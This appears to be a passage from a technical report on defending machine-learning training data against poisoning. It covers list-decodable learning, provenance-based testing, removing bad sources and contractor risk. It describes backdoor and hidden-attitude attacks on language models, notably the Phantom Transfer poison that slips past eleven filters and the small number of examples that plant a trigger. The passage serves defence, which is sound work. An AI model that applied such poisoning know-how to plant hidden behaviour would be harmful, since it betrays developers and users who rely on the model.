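If half the data are malicious, an attacker can make that half look just like honest data that support a different answer, so no method can identify the honest half from the data alone. But a learning algorithm can still produce a short list of candidate models, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to correct. The developer then uses trusted examples to choose among them.

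The method builds the list by first giving every training example its own version of the model's parameters and keeping these versions close together. An attacker can affect the honest examples' versions only by distorting the region that contains them all. If malicious examples distort that region a lot, the method removes them as outliers. The method then sorts the remaining versions into clusters, repeats the process within each cluster, and returns one candidate per cluster.

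Let α be the honest fraction of the data. For any ε up to ½, the method returns at most

1 / ((1 − ε)α)

candidates, and the distance between the best candidate and the right parameters is at most a constant times

(S/κ) × √(log(2/α) / (αε)).

S measures how much honest examples disagree about the best parameters, and κ measures how sharply the model's error rises as the parameters move away from their best values. If a quarter of the data are honest, the list has at most 8 candidates with ε = 0.5 and at most 4 with ε = 0.1, but choosing ε = 0.1 more than doubles the limit on the error. Reducing the honest fraction from 50 to 10 percent makes the limit about 3.3 times as large.

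Choosing from the list takes few trusted examples if the candidates differ clearly. Suppose one candidate predicts that 80 percent of honest users consider a newsletter spam, and the other predicts 20 percent. If the first is right, a developer who asks 11 trusted users and follows the majority will choose wrongly about 1 percent of the time. The number of trusted examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 10 equally distinct candidates to 100 doubles it.

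If the candidates predicted 80 and 79 percent, the developer would need about 35,000 trusted answers for the same reliability. Trusted examples therefore protect best against large distortions. They may not help at all against a backdoor if none contains the trigger.

The guarantee also requires several conditions:

- The honest examples must come from a single distribution and not vary too much. The trusted examples must come from the same distribution.
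- There must be enough honest examples, typically at least as many as the model has parameters.
- The model's error must have a single lowest point and rise steadily around it. Neural networks, including language models, generally don't satisfy this.

The method gives no useful guarantee even for some simple models. Charikar and colleagues give the example of linear classification, which many basic spam filters use. A classifier that gives every message a 50 percent chance of being spam has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, and the best possible loss is 0. The method's limit on the excess loss is a constant divided by √α, which is so large here that even this classifier satisfies it.

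*Learning from Untrusted Data* was the first of several papers on this problem. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that the earlier methods could produce only inaccurate candidates, so the model chosen with trusted examples was inaccurate too. It calls the best way to combine trusted and untrusted data an open question.

### Testing data by origin

Trusted examples can also help a developer identify bad sources. An early method tested examples one at a time, but a single example rarely has a measurable effect, so Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proposed testing all the data from one origin together:

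1. Use the provenance records to divide the untrusted data into groups, for example one for each device.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another on everything except one group.
3. Test both models on trusted examples.
4. If the model trained without the group is more accurate, discard the group.
5. Repeat for each of the other groups.

The number of training runs depends on the number of groups, not the number of examples. The records must be reliable, since an attacker who can forge the origin of an example can avoid the test or put the blame on someone else.

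The team tested the method on small classifiers, using artificial devices that each sent either only honest data or only poisoned data. In the first experiment, poisoning 200 of the 1,000 training examples lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The method needed at least 120 trusted examples to do better than no defence, and with 280 it was nearly as good as removing all the poison. The table shows accuracy in a later test, in which each device supplied 50 examples and guessing would be 50 percent accurate.

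| Malicious devices | No defence | Test by example | Test by device | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 93.1 |
| 20% | 62.1 | 65.9 | 72.8 | 93.0 |
| 30% | 50.2 | 50.6 | 73.0 | 92.6 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 83.3 | 92.5 |
| 70% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 91.4 |

Testing by device helped most when the attack was severe. When 10 percent of devices were malicious, it did worse than no defence, probably because it mistakenly discarded honest devices and lost 50 good examples each time. When 50 percent were malicious, it did surprisingly well in this test, but it gave no improvement when each device supplied 100 examples instead of 50.

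The trusted sets were also large compared with the training data. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, the method worked almost perfectly with 150 trusted examples, but the training set had only 120, so a developer could have trained on the trusted examples instead.

Baracaldo and colleagues also describe a version that needs no trusted data. It sets aside half of each group's examples for testing. When it tests a group, it also leaves that group's examples out of the test set so that an attacker can't influence their own result. In a small simulation, removing a malicious source's poison from the training data alone appeared to lower accuracy from 82 to 78 percent, because the test set still contained false labels. Removing the source's test examples as well raised accuracy from 82 to 93 percent, and the method correctly identified the source as malicious.

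An attacker can escape detection by using many origins. In the earlier spam-filter example with a quota of 20, the attacker has 200 accounts, and each supplies 20 of about 3.8 million reports. Removing one account leaves the other 199 in place, and accuracy would change too little to measure. Even with a trusted set of 10,000 messages, the smallest change the developer can see is one message, or 0.01 percentage points. Testing every account would also take more than a million training runs, and many honest accounts would look harmful by chance.

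Larger groups make the test more practical. If all 200 accounts opened in the same week, the developer could test that week's accounts as one group, though discarding the group would also remove the data of everyone else who joined that week. The researchers assumed that sources act independently and left collusion for future work.

The method can miss a backdoor even if all the poison comes from one source. It looks for groups of examples that lower accuracy on trusted data, and a well-made backdoor doesn't do this. Removing the poisoned group might even reduce that accuracy, because the group's ordinary examples were useful.

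When most of the untrusted data are poisoned, the researchers suggest training on trusted data alone and then adding the untrusted data one group at a time. This might expose a poisoned group that the original test misses, but it could overlook the kind of poison Clarke and colleagues studied, which takes effect only alongside enough clean data.

### Poison that survives inspection

Inspecting the content of each group more carefully is an alternative, but it can miss poisoned data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that hid a favourable attitude to a chosen person, country or religion in a dataset of ordinary questions and short answers. The answers looked harmless, but models fine-tuned on them adopted the attitude. Reviewers mostly failed to find the poison, even with information that no real developer would have.

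The poison survived 11 defences applied to the data. One used a language model given an exact description of the attack and its target, and another rewrote every answer. The main filters flagged at most 6 percent of the poisoned examples, about the same share as in clean data.

For one target, GPT-4.1 gave the planted answer 80 percent of the time after the team removed a tenth of the examples at random. It did so 64 percent of the time after the fully informed model filtered the examples, and 60 percent after they were rewritten. A classifier trained on samples of the actual poison stopped the attack for one of four targets. The same kinds of filter caught several older attacks almost completely, so they still help against less careful attackers.

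This attack depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Most of the experiments used datasets that contained only poisoned examples, as might happen if a developer bought all its fine-tuning data from one malicious vendor. A developer could therefore reduce the risk by limiting each vendor's share of the data, though the experiments don't establish a safe limit.

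Asking trained models directly about their preferences raised suspicion in every test of a model with the simple version of the attack, compared with 30 percent of tests of a clean model. This worked much less well when the attitude appeared only after a trigger. Draganov and colleagues conclude that developers need to combine records of where data came from, checks on whole datasets and audits of trained models. They did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot the poison, and their attack suits only datasets in which short answers are normal.

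### Removing a bad source

Provenance records are also useful after an attack. A developer that learns a source was malicious can use them to find and remove all the data from that source, then retrain the model. This works against backdoors and hidden attitudes too, because the developer doesn't need to know which examples are harmful or what they were meant to do. But the developer does need some reason to suspect the source, such as a security breach at a vendor.

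The records have to cover both the original files and anything the developer made from them, such as cropped images, translated text, or new examples generated from the text. They also have to list which models trained on the data. The NSA guidance recommends tracking this for each line of models.

The work needed to remove a source's data depends on how the developer trains the model. A developer who retrains a spam filter from scratch every week can leave the source out of the next run. With Levine and Feizi's voting method, the developer can assign each account's reports to one of 200 classifiers, so removing 13 malicious accounts requires retraining at most 13 classifiers.

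A model that developers update continually is harder to repair after they discover a bad source, because each version builds on the last. They can return to a version from before the source began contributing, but they then lose every later improvement. If they kept the other data, they can repeat the later training without the bad source. Even that would be difficult for Cursor's models, which train on users' responses to their suggestions, because the repaired version would have shown users different suggestions.

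For a large language model, repeating the pre-training may cost too much, and continued training on clean data often weakens a backdoor only slowly.

A database that never deletes anything also conflicts with some users' wish to have their data erased. The NSA guidance accepts that developers will sometimes need to delete old material. Developers could delete the content and keep only a record that it existed, where it came from, and which models were trained on it. They could then still identify affected models, but might not be able to repeat the training exactly.

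If a developer discards a whole source whenever it finds some poison there, an attacker can get a valuable source excluded by planting a few bad examples in it. The developer could first check whether the poison came from one contributor and, if so, remove only that contributor's data.

### When the origin gets lost

Records are reliable only if they keep the data's original source through every later step. Suppose a developer has its own language model summarise web pages and trains on the summaries. If the database lists the developer's model as the source, the summaries look trustworthy, although their claims still come from strangers. This is a realistic risk, because most of the claims that Graf and colleagues planted survived rewriting by a model.

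In Karunanidhi's summary, Louck argues that how a system produced a piece of content is not a reason to trust it. An attacker can disguise the origin of a statement by getting a trusted model to summarise it, getting a trusted tool to repeat it, or making several sources appear to confirm it. Louck proposes attaching a record of its origin to each piece of data when it first enters the system, in a form that later steps can't change. The system can then raise the level of trust only after it finds independent confirmation. The argument concerns the memory of AI agents, but it applies equally to training data that a model has rewritten.

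A simple rule for training data would be to give every derived example the trust level of its least trusted source. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted page would then be untrusted, and would count towards any limit the developer sets on untrusted data.

One defense is to accept an image and its caption only if many websites carry them. An attacker can weaken this defense by posting the same pair on many sites, unless the developer checks that the sites are independent.

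Treating untrusted data very strictly can do as much harm as the poison. In Karunanidhi's experiment, false statements that made up 1.2 percent of an agent's memory reduced the share of questions it answered correctly from 85 to 30 percent. Ranking untrusted statements much lower raised this to 70 percent in a version where most untrusted statements were harmless. But when the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the ranking excluded all of them, and the agent answered only 4 percent of questions correctly. Karunanidhi suggests instead reserving a limited number of places for untrusted material, which amounts to a quota, but has not built such a system.

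### Insiders and contractors

Employees can bypass many of the controls on outsiders. Someone with access to the database could add false examples, change labels or remove a source's warning flag. The NSA guidance recommends protecting data against insiders as soon as it arrives and restricting access based on its sensitivity. If changes are signed and kept in a record that nobody can rewrite, an employee can't easily hide an edit or blame a colleague for it.

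But an employee who is allowed to make changes can sign a bad one, and the signature will be valid. To prevent this, the developer could keep the signing keys away from the people who prepare the data and require a second person to approve each large change. It could also apply quotas to employees' additions, as it does to users' reports. These measures slow routine work, so a developer might limit them to small, influential datasets, such as the fine-tuning examples or the golden dataset used for final tests.

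Contractors who write and label examples can cause harm with only their ordinary access. If 40 contractors each write 250 examples for a fine-tuning set of 10,000, each controls 2.5 percent of the data. Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 poisoned examples to plant a language switch in GPT-3.5-turbo, so a single contractor could supply enough. Limiting each contractor to 20 examples would force an attacker to recruit three to five of them, but the developer would have to hire and train 500 people instead of 40.

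Limiting what each contractor can choose may be cheaper. If the developer writes the questions and assigns them at random, a contractor can't insert an unusual trigger phrase into them, but could still pick a trigger word that already appears in some of them. A second contractor could review each answer, which should catch plain errors and insecure code but probably not a subtle attitude like those in the Phantom Transfer experiments.

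Testing by origin is also more practical here than for public reports. With 40 contractors, a developer needs about 40 extra training runs, each on a small dataset. The developer can compare the resulting models on unusual inputs as well as on accuracy, but must still guess what a trigger might look like.

Quotas and tests both require the developer to know who wrote the examples. Contractors may pass work on to others or have a chatbot write their answers. The records could then list 40 independent people when one model wrote most of the text, and any hidden bias in that model could reach a large share of the dataset. A developer who allows contractors to use such tools should record which model each contractor used and count all of a model's output as one source.
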